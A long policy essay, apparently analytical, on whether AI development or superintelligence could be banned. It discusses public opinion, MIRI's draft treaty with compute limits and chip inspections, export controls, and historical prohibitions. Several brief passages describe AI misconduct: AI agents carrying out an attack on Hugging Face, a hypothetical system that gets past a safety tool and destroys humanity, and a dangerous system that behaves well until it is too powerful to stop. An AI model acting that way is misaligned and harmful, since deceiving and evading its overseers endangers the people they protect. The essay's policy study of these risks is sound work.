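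People can oppose a technology without wanting to outlaw it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people without being told to, but want to slow development rather than stop it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, had commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In it, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Because this majority combines the two answers, it doesn't show how many people would still object to superhuman AI if it were proven safe.

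All these polls except the Future of Life Institute's came after the attack on Hugging Face, and the two from late September also followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so some of the alarm may fade. It is also easy to oppose something nobody has built. In 2017, 47% of Americans told the Sentience Institute, a think tank, that they supported a ban on slaughterhouses, though nearly all Americans ate meat.

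### What staff, investors and customers did

If Miller is right, disapproval will drive staff away, and a few have left. Coxon and Mrinank Sharma both resigned from Anthropic with public warnings. But far more of the worried staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" and kept their jobs. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million each. Pay on that scale shows how much a company would lose if its best researchers left, but it also gives them a strong reason to stay.

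Counting resignations misses the people who never applied. One reader told Miller that he knew of many bright people who would probably be working on more powerful AI if they didn't think it might cause human extinction. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted such people, and others with the same fear have joined AI companies to make the technology safer.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the contract was worth very little to Google, other firms took over the work, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025. Employees who wanted Google to stop training frontier models would be asking it to give up far more.

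Investors have shown little sign of disgust. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Experience with older stigmatised industries suggests that if some investors left, others would replace them. The economists Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2009 that American pension funds and universities held fewer shares in tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies than other investors did. Those shares earned unusually high returns, presumably because they were cheap, and investors without such qualms could buy them. Still, even a modest rise in the cost of capital would affect a frontier developer more than a cigarette company, because the developer has to raise billions every year.

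AI developers have also kept gaining customers. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Anthropic's annualized sales rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion by February 2026. Early in 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions because of OpenAI's political ties. When OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon at the end of February, Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. Some customers had switched from one frontier developer to another out of moral anger, which did nothing to slow frontier development.

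This evidence shows that the hostility pollsters found in 2026 had not yet harmed the industry much, except where local residents stopped data centres. It does not refute Miller, who allowed twenty years for the backlash to work.

### Why people use what they condemn

An October 2026 poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* suggests why so many people disapprove of AI but still use it. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad for them. Among people under 30, who have adopted AI fastest, 65% said it was bad for society. A third of all respondents saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction.

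These answers are not necessarily hypocritical. A student who stops using a chatbot loses all of its help without noticeably affecting OpenAI. Some people have to use AI at work. Others, like Stop the AI Race, object to the next model but not the current one. A law would suit many of them better than a boycott, because it would bind everyone at once. Miller may have the order wrong, since people who won't give up AI on their own might still vote to restrict it.

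Using AI already carries some stigma. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four experiments in three countries, with 1,219 participants, that compared people who did a task with AI and people who did it alone. Participants judged the AI users to be of lower moral character, largely because they seemed to have made less effort. This is closer to contempt for laziness than to horror at a dangerous technology. It applies to someone who asked AI for help with an email, but not necessarily to the engineer who trained the model, who may have worked very hard. It may also teach people to hide their use of AI rather than to stop, just as disapproval of pornography has mostly made people watch it in private.

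### What a taboo would look like

A large majority could oppose superintelligence in polls like these for years without a taboo forming. To test for a taboo, pollsters could adapt the moralisation researchers' question about using AI to ask about building superintelligence. They could also ask whether the United States should hold back even if China did not. In survey experiments, many Americans approved of a nuclear strike when it offered a military advantage, and they might make a similar exception for AI.

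Behaviour would be stronger evidence of a taboo. If one were forming, engineers with other good offers would turn down frontier laboratories even at much higher pay, and those who accepted would avoid telling people where they worked. Universities would refuse the laboratories' money, and a company that trained a larger model would try to hide it. Banks and cloud companies would drop the laboratories as customers without any law requiring it, because they would expect to lose business otherwise.

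## What can still be restricted once AI models have been copied

People would still have the models they had already downloaded even if every frontier laboratory lost its staff and investors. No government can find every copy of an open-weight model, just as none could recall PGP encryption software or the plans for the 3D-printed pistol. Preventing stronger models is a different task, because somebody still has to train them.

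Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, base a draft treaty on the difference between using a copied model and training it further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. They accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but they think governments could prevent further training of copied models, which developers call post-training, on a large scale.

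### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a wider gap of six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. In October it ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model for such work.

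Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, so the real gap may be larger. But customers are finding the open models useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic built its business on.

At the present pace, anyone will be able to download a model about as capable as today's best closed model by next spring or summer. Halting training a year from now would leave much more capable models publicly available than halting it today.

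The lag might grow if the leading companies stopped building stronger models, because followers would have nothing new to imitate. Followers know which approaches have worked, and some train on closed models' answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

### Who could control each ingredient

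Methods have spread furthest. Researchers have published the transformer design that today's models are based on, along with much of what they know about training such models. Frontier developers keep their newest methods secret, so companies or governments could still restrict those, at least until an employee takes them elsewhere or a rival works them out.

A few companies hold the weights of closed models and can guard them, and a government could ban their publication. But by mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) each, and had published the weights of many of them.

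Tens of millions of people may know the basics of AI, but few could train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors listed in six developers' technical reports and estimated that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Only hundreds of these may be critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget. Governments can restrict where such people travel or pay them to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994. But researchers can emigrate, and MIRI warns that even a few of them could greatly help a country outside an agreement.

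Chips are much easier to control because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for them. TSMC needs machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips use. So the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could together control most new production, though China is developing its own supply chain. Chips already in use are harder to track, but they wear out or become obsolete within several years.

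Large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find one with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from its buildings and power use, and can probably find one with 10,000. The researchers are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The government of the country where a data centre is located controls the land and the electricity supply, so it could close any centre it knew about. Foreign governments would need its cooperation.

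Large-scale hosting, which means running a model for many customers, also takes a lot of chips. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion weights, far too many for an ordinary home computer. Most people who use a model this large use it through a hosting company. A government could license these companies or order them to stop offering a model. Owners of suitable servers would keep running it, but it would reach far fewer people, much as closing Napster made songs harder to find without deleting them. A host in another country could still serve customers unless the customers' own government blocked it.

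### How efficiency gains weaken a compute limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so any fixed limit on training compute restricts less each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, someone with a hundredth of the compute needed today must wait t years, where gᵗ = 100, so t = ln(100)/ln(g).

Estimates of g vary widely. Aaron Scher and colleagues use a value of 3, taken from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which covered language models released between 2012 and 2023. Ho's later work, which used newer models and a broader measure of capability, suggested about 6. In a December 2025 blog post, Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, suggested that the true figure since 2023 might be between 16 and 60, but he warned that his analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

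| Value of g | Basis | Years until a hundredth of today's compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho's 2024 study | 4.2 |
| 6 | Ho's later estimate | 2.6 |
| 60 | Top of Scher's range | 1.1 |

Comparing individual models shows why g is hard to measure. By Epoch AI's estimates, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, but used about an eighth of the training compute. Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored xAI's Grok 4, released half a year earlier, with roughly one eighty-sixth of the training compute. The compute needed to reach a given score cannot have fallen nearly that fast across the industry. The later developers may have learned from earlier models, and xAI may have used far more compute than it needed. Epoch AI also labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative.

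The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leave those below 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of that limit, unmonitored. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, then in a little over four years anyone could train a model as capable as one trained at the limit today without being monitored. The run would take about a week on 16 H100s.

An actor that keeps adding chips catches up sooner. If its compute doubles every year, 2g replaces g in the formula, and at g = 3 the wait falls from 4.2 years to 2.6. Restricting the supply of chips therefore delays such an actor even if methods keep improving just as fast.

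Limits on research might lower g. Researchers find better methods by running many experiments, and OpenAI appears to have used most of its computing power in 2024 on experiments rather than final training runs. Some improvements show their full value only in large models, so a ban on large training runs would make them harder to discover. Discoveries would also spread more slowly, because fewer people would work in the field and nobody would be free to publish. If these measures cut g to 1.5, the wait in the example would be more than eleven years.

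No government has tried this, so we can only guess how large the effect would be. A single idea can also make a big difference. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of ordinary progress. A few people with modest computers might find another improvement like it.

This matters more the longer a halt is meant to last. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Over those fourteen years, a g of 3 would cut the compute needed by a factor of nearly five million. A g of 1.2 would cut it by a factor of about thirteen, which inspectors might be able to handle.

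### What the MIRI draft would require

Article I of the fifteen-article draft treaty forbids developing superintelligence or anything that materially advances towards it. The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council that decides by consensus (Article III). Other countries would join later. A technical body would do the daily work, and its head could immediately tighten the limits for thirty days if waiting seemed dangerous.

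Articles II and IV set the compute thresholds. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is below what several existing models used. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much, and Kimi K2.5 almost six times. The ceiling is low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because methods are expected to improve. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to hand over the code, let inspectors examine the data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Post-training of older models would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

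Article V covers existing chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters above the threshold might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely. Under Article VI, inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

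Inspectors would also have to check what the chips are doing (Article VII). They could install cameras, measure power use, or repeat a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. They could also require slow cables between chips, which would hinder training more than running a finished model, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. A chip that could securely report its own use would need less supervision, but the authors expect a robust version to take two to five years to develop. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not yet verify.

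The research rules in Article VIII are probably the most intrusive part. They restrict work on more efficient training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. They also forbid funding, teaching or publishing the most dangerous of this work. To enforce the rules, inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations (Article IX). Article X offers asylum to whistleblowers and allows inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice.

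Those inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself, just as Russia can block an investigation under the biological weapons treaty. The draft compensates for this weakness by letting each country run intelligence operations against the other and requiring both not to interfere with them.

Article XII applies to both members and non-members. Against a country that seemed to be building superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed, they could sabotage the project electronically or bomb its data centres, and other members would agree not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters (Article XV). MIRI also proposes incentives for staying in, such as access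 to the members' supervised computers, and a ban on importing AI services from countries that stay out.

### The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026), a shorter version for general readers, says that Article I follows the first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rest of the draft also borrows methods of nuclear control, such as inspectors, cameras and controls on the scarcest materials. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, cites the nuclear treaty's bargain over bombs and reactors as a precedent. Under the draft, countries would give up frontier training but could keep running existing AI on monitored chips.

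The AI treaty would have to work far better than the nuclear one, which most people still consider a success even though four countries built bombs outside it. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of one superintelligence to that of a nuclear war, so even one violation could defeat the AI treaty's purpose.

MIRI suggests that governments work toward the full draft in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. They would then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of the second step, though neither government has said it wants to go further.

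### How well chip controls have worked

The United States has partly tested chip controls since October 2022, when it barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a slightly weaker chip that complied with the rules. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20.

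Policy then became erratic. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. By then China was discouraging its companies from buying American chips. In November 2026 the United States tightened its restrictions again.

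Smugglers have also evaded the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, and its best guess was 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent banned chips in other countries. Huawei obtained a large number of processors from TSMC through an intermediary before TSMC stopped the shipments.

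The controls have still had some effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on chips, not a lack of money. ASML has never delivered its most advanced machines to China. An American official estimated in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Epoch AI's compute estimates for several leading Chinese open-weight models from 2025 and January 2026 are each less than a tenth of its rough figure for GPT-5. Smaller budgets may explain some of that difference.

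But the Chinese developers still produced models that trailed the frontier by only months. Chip controls alone have evidently done little to delay advances in what models can do, because better methods and imitation made up for much of the missing compute. This is a reason to take the draft's restrictions on research seriously, even though they are unattractive.

The draft's chip controls might work better than the American ones because they assume that China is a member. Chinese customs officers would then look for smuggled chips, and China, the country most able to build a rival supply chain, would be bound by the controls. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies cooperated, no one else could realistically make the latest chips.

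### Surveillance, lost benefits and cheating

Inspectors who can read training code, interview scientists and track their jobs could abuse those powers. The draft would also give two governments, one of them a dictatorship, a veto over much of computer science. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse parts of the draft, and suggest keeping the inspectors' authority narrow and their work transparent. They argue that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. That argument will persuade people who think superintelligence is near, but anyone who doubts that will see the surveillance as a definite drawback with a speculative benefit.

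American courts might also reject some of the draft's restrictions. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, judges treated source code as protected speech, and a ban on teaching and publishing certain AI research would go further than the export rules challenged in those cases. The draft cites a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as someone produces it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law is constitutional.

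An effective halt would also deprive people of any benefits of better general-purpose models. The paper concedes this, along with losses for industry and investors and the end of the American lead. It proposes keeping existing models running and encouraging specialised AI for purposes such as drug discovery. How much people lost would depend on how far specialised tools can replace general ones, which the companies and the campaigners disagree about. As with the closure of German nuclear plants, most of the people harmed would never know it, because patients can't tell that an undiscovered drug would have helped them.

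Smuggling would remain possible, since 16 H100s fit into two ordinary servers, but 16 chips would need two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. To reach it much sooner, a smuggler would have to collect and connect hundreds of chips, which would use more power and involve more people who might reveal the operation. The greater danger is that efficiency gains would eventually make 16 chips enough.

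Secret state projects are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice any large effort with many researchers and chips. Western governments missed the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme for years, but a big data centre is harder to disguise than a vaccine laboratory because it uses so much electricity. However, the draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive military sites, where a government would be most likely to cheat. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a few researchers using common hardware and a completely different approach to AI could escape notice.

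The United States or China could also leave the agreement. The draft estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, others would need perhaps two years. Neither could therefore safely ignore the other, and together they would still have to restrain everyone else. Article XV requires a country to surrender its chips before it leaves, but a government that had decided to race would be unlikely to comply. The draft mentions stronger guarantees, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, but it is hard to imagine either military accepting them. The threat of bombing is not very credible against a country with nuclear weapons, so the agreement would hold only while both governments believed that winning the race would be a disaster for them too.

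An article in Persuasion argues for such a treaty but admits there is "minimal appetite in Washington" for international cooperation. It adds that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries it recognised as nuclear states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, keep their weapons, whereas an AI treaty would require the two leading countries to stop the work they are competing on.

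## What the cases have in common and where AI differs

Few earlier restrictions asked people to give up as much as an AI treaty would, as the table shows.

| Technology | What the rule forbids | What people gave up | Can others see violations? | Chokepoint | Who enforces it | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, use | First use in war | Possibly a lot in Korea, little in later wars | Yes, at once | None | Leaders' conscience, reputation and fear | No use since 1945 |
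| Nuclear weapons, spread | Acquisition by most states | Little for most, a lot for a few | Usually | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Inspectors, Security Council, allies | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | Development and possession | Little, in Nixon's view | Rarely | Skilled staff | Hardly anyone | 189 members, one huge violation, few attacks |
| Mirror bacteria | Creation | Almost nothing yet | Unclear | A few laboratories | Scientists and funders | Nobody known to be trying |
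| Landmines | Use, production, stockpiling, trade | Little in 1997, more near Russia now | Usually, afterwards | None | Campaigners, other members | 162 members, five departures |
| Autonomous weapons | Attacks without human control (proposed) | A lot | Rarely | None | Nobody yet | No treaty |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Some experiments | Seven months | Mostly, in a small field | Research funding | Scientists | Replaced by safety rules |
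| Human cloning | Cloned babies | Little | Rarely | Fertility clinics | National laws, funders | No confirmed birth |
| Embryo editing | Edited babies | Little so far | Rarely | Fertility clinics | Laws, funders, courts | Three children, several start-ups |
| Nuclear power | Reactors, in some countries | Cheap, clean electricity | Yes | Sites and licences | Regulators, courts, voters | Several countries reversing |
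| Modified crops in Europe | Unapproved crops | Little for shops, more for seed firms | Yes, with testing | Approvals, supermarkets | Retailers and governments | One crop grown, feed still imported |
| Solar geoengineering | Outdoor tests | Little profit, perhaps large public benefits | Only if large | Research funding | Scientists and campaigners | Tests cancelled, start-ups active |
| Encryption | Export of strong products | Large foreign sales | Sales yes, copies no | Software companies | American officials | Mostly lifted in 2000 |
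| Shared music | Unlicensed copying | Free songs | Partly | File-sharing services | Record companies, courts | Most listeners use legal services |
| Printable guns | Posting files, selling untraceable kits | Little | Kits yes, files rarely | Kit sellers | American regulators, courts | Kits restricted, files circulating |

The clearest pattern is that most of the restrictions that lasted required people to give up little. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Few of the restrictions in the table clearly fit that description.

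Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied past arms control and think success depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value, and on whether a ban is feasible. In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Rick Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons for AI from AI Impacts' studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. His lessons rest on only three cases, and he warns that he wrote more confidently than he felt.

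### A simple line and a small sacrifice

A rule is easier to keep if everyone can tell what would break it. The nuclear taboo covers every nuclear weapon, so nobody has to decide whether a particular bomb is small enough to use. CNAS (2022) notes that the ban on blinding lasers has worked well, whereas limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed. Those limits allowed the weapons and forbade only some uses of them. The biological weapons treaty counts against this pattern, because nearly every country has joined and few have used such weapons, even though the legality of a vial of pathogens depends on its owner's intentions.

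People also find it easier to give up something they can replace. British supermarkets dropped genetically modified soy because ordinary soy was just as good. The best counterexample is Germany, which closed its reactors at great cost to energy companies and the public.

AI Impacts adds that it matters who would have benefited. Challenge trials might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines. It is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much from the extra month. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. It expects AI companies to capture the value of their work more easily than reactor builders could, which would give them more reason to resist a ban.

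### Violations that others can see, and something scarce to control

The treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union got away with running an enormous weapons programme for years. Most arms agreements have had the same weakness. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two major non-nuclear ones, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. The members of the European treaty have since abandoned it.

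A cloned child would look like any other, yet as far as anyone knows nobody has produced one. People follow some rules without inspectors because they have little desire to break them. When they do want to break them, inspection alone won't produce an agreement, because verification cannot create "a mutual interest in restraint where none exists", as War on the Rocks puts it.

A physical chokepoint makes a rule easier to enforce because fewer people have to be watched. Controls on uranium and plutonium have kept most countries from building a bomb, but the American government could not recall a free encryption program that anyone could copy. A chokepoint isn't always necessary, since the norm against using nuclear weapons has held among governments that already have all the material they need. It matters most when someone would otherwise be eager to break the rule. Someone would be eager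 to break a rule against developing AI, and the scarce chips that developers depend on could serve as the chokepoint.

### Scientists, governments and timing

Scientists have the most influence while a field is young. Climate scientists kept geoengineering research rare for decades, until one eminent chemist made it respectable. AI Impacts suggests that politicians and the public defer to whatever they take to be the official scientific view. Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops is an exception, since large reviews found no special danger but hardly changed opinion. In AI, scientists disagree about the danger, and AI Impacts doubts they could make the field taboo now that so many have built careers in it.

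Campaigners against landmines had the support of Canada's foreign minister, who called the conference that produced a treaty. The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 didn't need a minister, but they were asking only a small group of colleagues to wait. Restricting something as valuable as AI probably requires an official with the power to refuse permission. Regulators can block things worth billions, according to AI Impacts, partly because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something good. The United States has no agency that can refuse permission for a frontier training run. AI Impacts also observes that norms are mostly local, and a strict American regulator would have no authority over a Chinese laboratory.

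The biologists who renounced mirror bacteria acted before anyone had a product to defend. Campaigners against landmines succeeded after more than fifty countries had made mines, though by then many generals thought the weapons were dispensable. Early restrictions can also have lasting effects. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by a roughly constant fraction. When countries built fewer reactors, the industry lost much of this benefit. The same may not happen in AI, because a company could develop a dangerous model without selling it to many customers.

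*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agree that they should. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, researchers keep publishing ways to train one model across many sites, and companies are trying to automate AI research. Nobody knows how many chips, spread across how many places, would make AI impossible to restrain, so governments may pass that point before they notice it.

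### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Writers on AI policy compare AI with nuclear technology more often than with anything else in the table. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of those also warn against copying the agency directly. Software is harder to monitor than uranium and changes faster, private companies lead AI development, and governments don't agree about the danger of AI the way they did about the bomb after Hiroshima.

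Even the comparison between chips and uranium, which looks like the closest match, has limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect. Nuclear technology also has no equivalent of a trained model, which someone can publish for everyone to use.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to one work in the review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. On that view, an AI treaty that froze an American lead would probably fail too. According to another work, Soviet spies obtained the Manhattan Project's secrets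 despite tight security, so a government can't count on secrecy to win time for safety research.

Hatz also reports the limits of such reasoning. Nuclear history happened only once, so researchers can't test how a different decision would have changed it. AI is developing so fast that a different part of that history may become the most relevant before researchers finish studying it. The review included only works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so it can't show whether another comparison would be more informative.

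### When accidents lead to bans

Accidents and scandals have usually led to safety rules rather than bans. After the Three Mile Island accident, American regulators demanded safer reactors. In 1972 a newspaper revealed that health officials had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis so that researchers could study the disease. Congress responded by requiring ethics review of experiments on people rather than banning them. In both cases people still wanted what the activity provided and believed that better rules could prevent a repeat.

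Italy and Germany went further after Chernobyl and Fukushima. In both countries, organised opponents already knew what they wanted and had a vote at which they could win it. Italy also had few reactors to lose. The Hindenburg explosion in 1937 ended passenger travel by airship, but aeroplanes were about to take over the long routes anyway. An accident seems most likely to produce a ban when people can manage without the technology and a movement is ready with a demand.

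Opponents still cite Fukushima and Tuskegee many years later. AI Impacts can't tell how much these events caused the opposition and how much they just give opponents memorable examples.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an AI accident could lead to a ban only if it were large, AI were clearly responsible, and there were no easy fix. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was clearly the work of AI agents, but it killed nobody, and OpenAI treated it as a security problem it could solve.

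### Preventing accidents or using them

The three philosophers also argue that preventing accidents could be dangerous in the long run. They imagine that in 2030 a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. So they want people who worry about AI to put more effort into getting bans passed after accidents. They add that such people may have reason to prefer laws that punish companies after an accident over licences that would prevent it.

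In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely in order to bring about a ban that may never come or may prove unnecessary. They also doubt that this strategy would work, because companies would call a small accident a glitch, a very large one might come too late, and a dangerous system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. Kate Vredenburgh adds that a regulator who stayed lax, hoping for a useful accident, would be using its victims merely as a means.

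Cappelen and colleagues reply that they support only responding better to accidents, not causing them or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. This answers most of the objection well, but it doesn't fully cover their point about licences, because someone who opposes a licence so that more accidents will happen is surely allowing them.

Vredenburgh also explains why governments might not act unless there is an accident. Each new model adds only a little risk, so an official who judges models one at a time could reasonably approve every one, even if the whole series is too dangerous. But an accident may not help if the danger builds gradually. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks' reserves shrank for years without an obvious failure that might have prompted stricter rules.

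Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use job losses to win a ban. They think sudden mass unemployment could unite workers across borders, and that campaigners might at first have to support faster automation. They admit that this would require some people to speed up the harm while others organised the people harmed, and that the plan could undermine itself if the public found out.

Cappelen and colleagues know of no case in which labour unrest permanently banned automation in a whole field. They do mention New Jersey, where a law inspired by worries about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. American workers also have little influence over Chinese policy, and rapid automation would make economies more dependent on AI and a ban harder to enforce. The last point seems decisive against deliberately speeding up automation, since campaigners would be making it harder for people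 to give up AI.

### Why one violation may be too many

Most of the bans in the table could fail occasionally and still do a lot of good. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so stopping half of them removes about half the problem. But a single superintelligence might endanger everyone. If so, AI Impacts warns, even a ban as successful as the restrictions on nuclear power would not be enough.

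Suppose that 50 companies or governments could build such a system, and that each has a 0.99 probability of complying with a ban in any given year. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all of them comply is about 0.61 (0.99⁵⁰) for one year and less than 0.01 (0.99⁵⁰⁰) for ten years. On average, there would be about five violations in the decade, which would be a very good record for a landmine treaty.

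For a 90% chance of ten years without a violation, each of the 50 developers would need a 0.9998 probability of complying each year. Compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been lower. If about thirty governments could have built a bomb since 1970 and four did, the yearly compliance rate was roughly 0.998. At that rate, 50 AI developers would have about a one in three chance of going ten years without a violation. Reducing the number of developers helps much more. With five developers instead of 50, each complying with probability 0.99 a year, the chance of ten years without a violation is again about 0.61.

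The calculation assumes that actors break the rule independently, but a war or a technical breakthrough could lead many to break it together. Five countries, for example, left the mine treaty within months of one another because of Russia. Violations would then be concentrated in fewer years. In the extreme case, where all 50 actors always act alike, the chance of a decade without a violation rises to about 0.90, but any violation would involve all 50.

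One violation can also lead to others. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors have access to a technology and one defection gives the rest a reason to follow. This is a problem even if the first violator fails.

The example also leaves out enforcement and changes over time. Training a powerful model takes months, and inspectors could stop it if they noticed in time. But the number of capable actors would grow as better methods reduced the compute needed. Both factors affect the result at least as much as the exact compliance rate.

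### Four possible prohibitions

Campaigners and governments could try to prohibit all AI, training above a compute limit, superintelligence, or particular uses of AI. The table applies the seven conditions to each.

| Condition | All AI | Training above a compute limit | Superintelligence | Particular uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple line | No | Yes, a number | No agreed test | Yes, for some |
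| Low or replaceable benefits | No | Disputed | Disputed, but nobody has the benefits yet | Often |
| Visible violations | No | Yes, for large runs | Only through the training required | Sometimes |
| Scientists' support | Very little | Divided | Considerable, but no consensus | Broad, for some |
| Allies in government | Hardly any | Few | Some legislators | Yes, for some |
| Action before an industry exists | No | No | Partly | Sometimes |
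| A physical chokepoint | Not for small models | Yes, chips | Chips, while training needs many | Rarely |

A ban on all AI meets none of the conditions. Hundreds of millions of people would have to give up something they already use, and much AI runs on ordinary computers. AI also includes spam filters and route planners, which almost nobody wants to outlaw.

A compute limit is the easiest of the four to enforce. It would require the leading companies to stop their most valuable work, though customers could keep the models they have. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger, and a different approach to AI might need far fewer of them. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty therefore allows restrictions on other kinds of research, including work on AI modelled on the brain.

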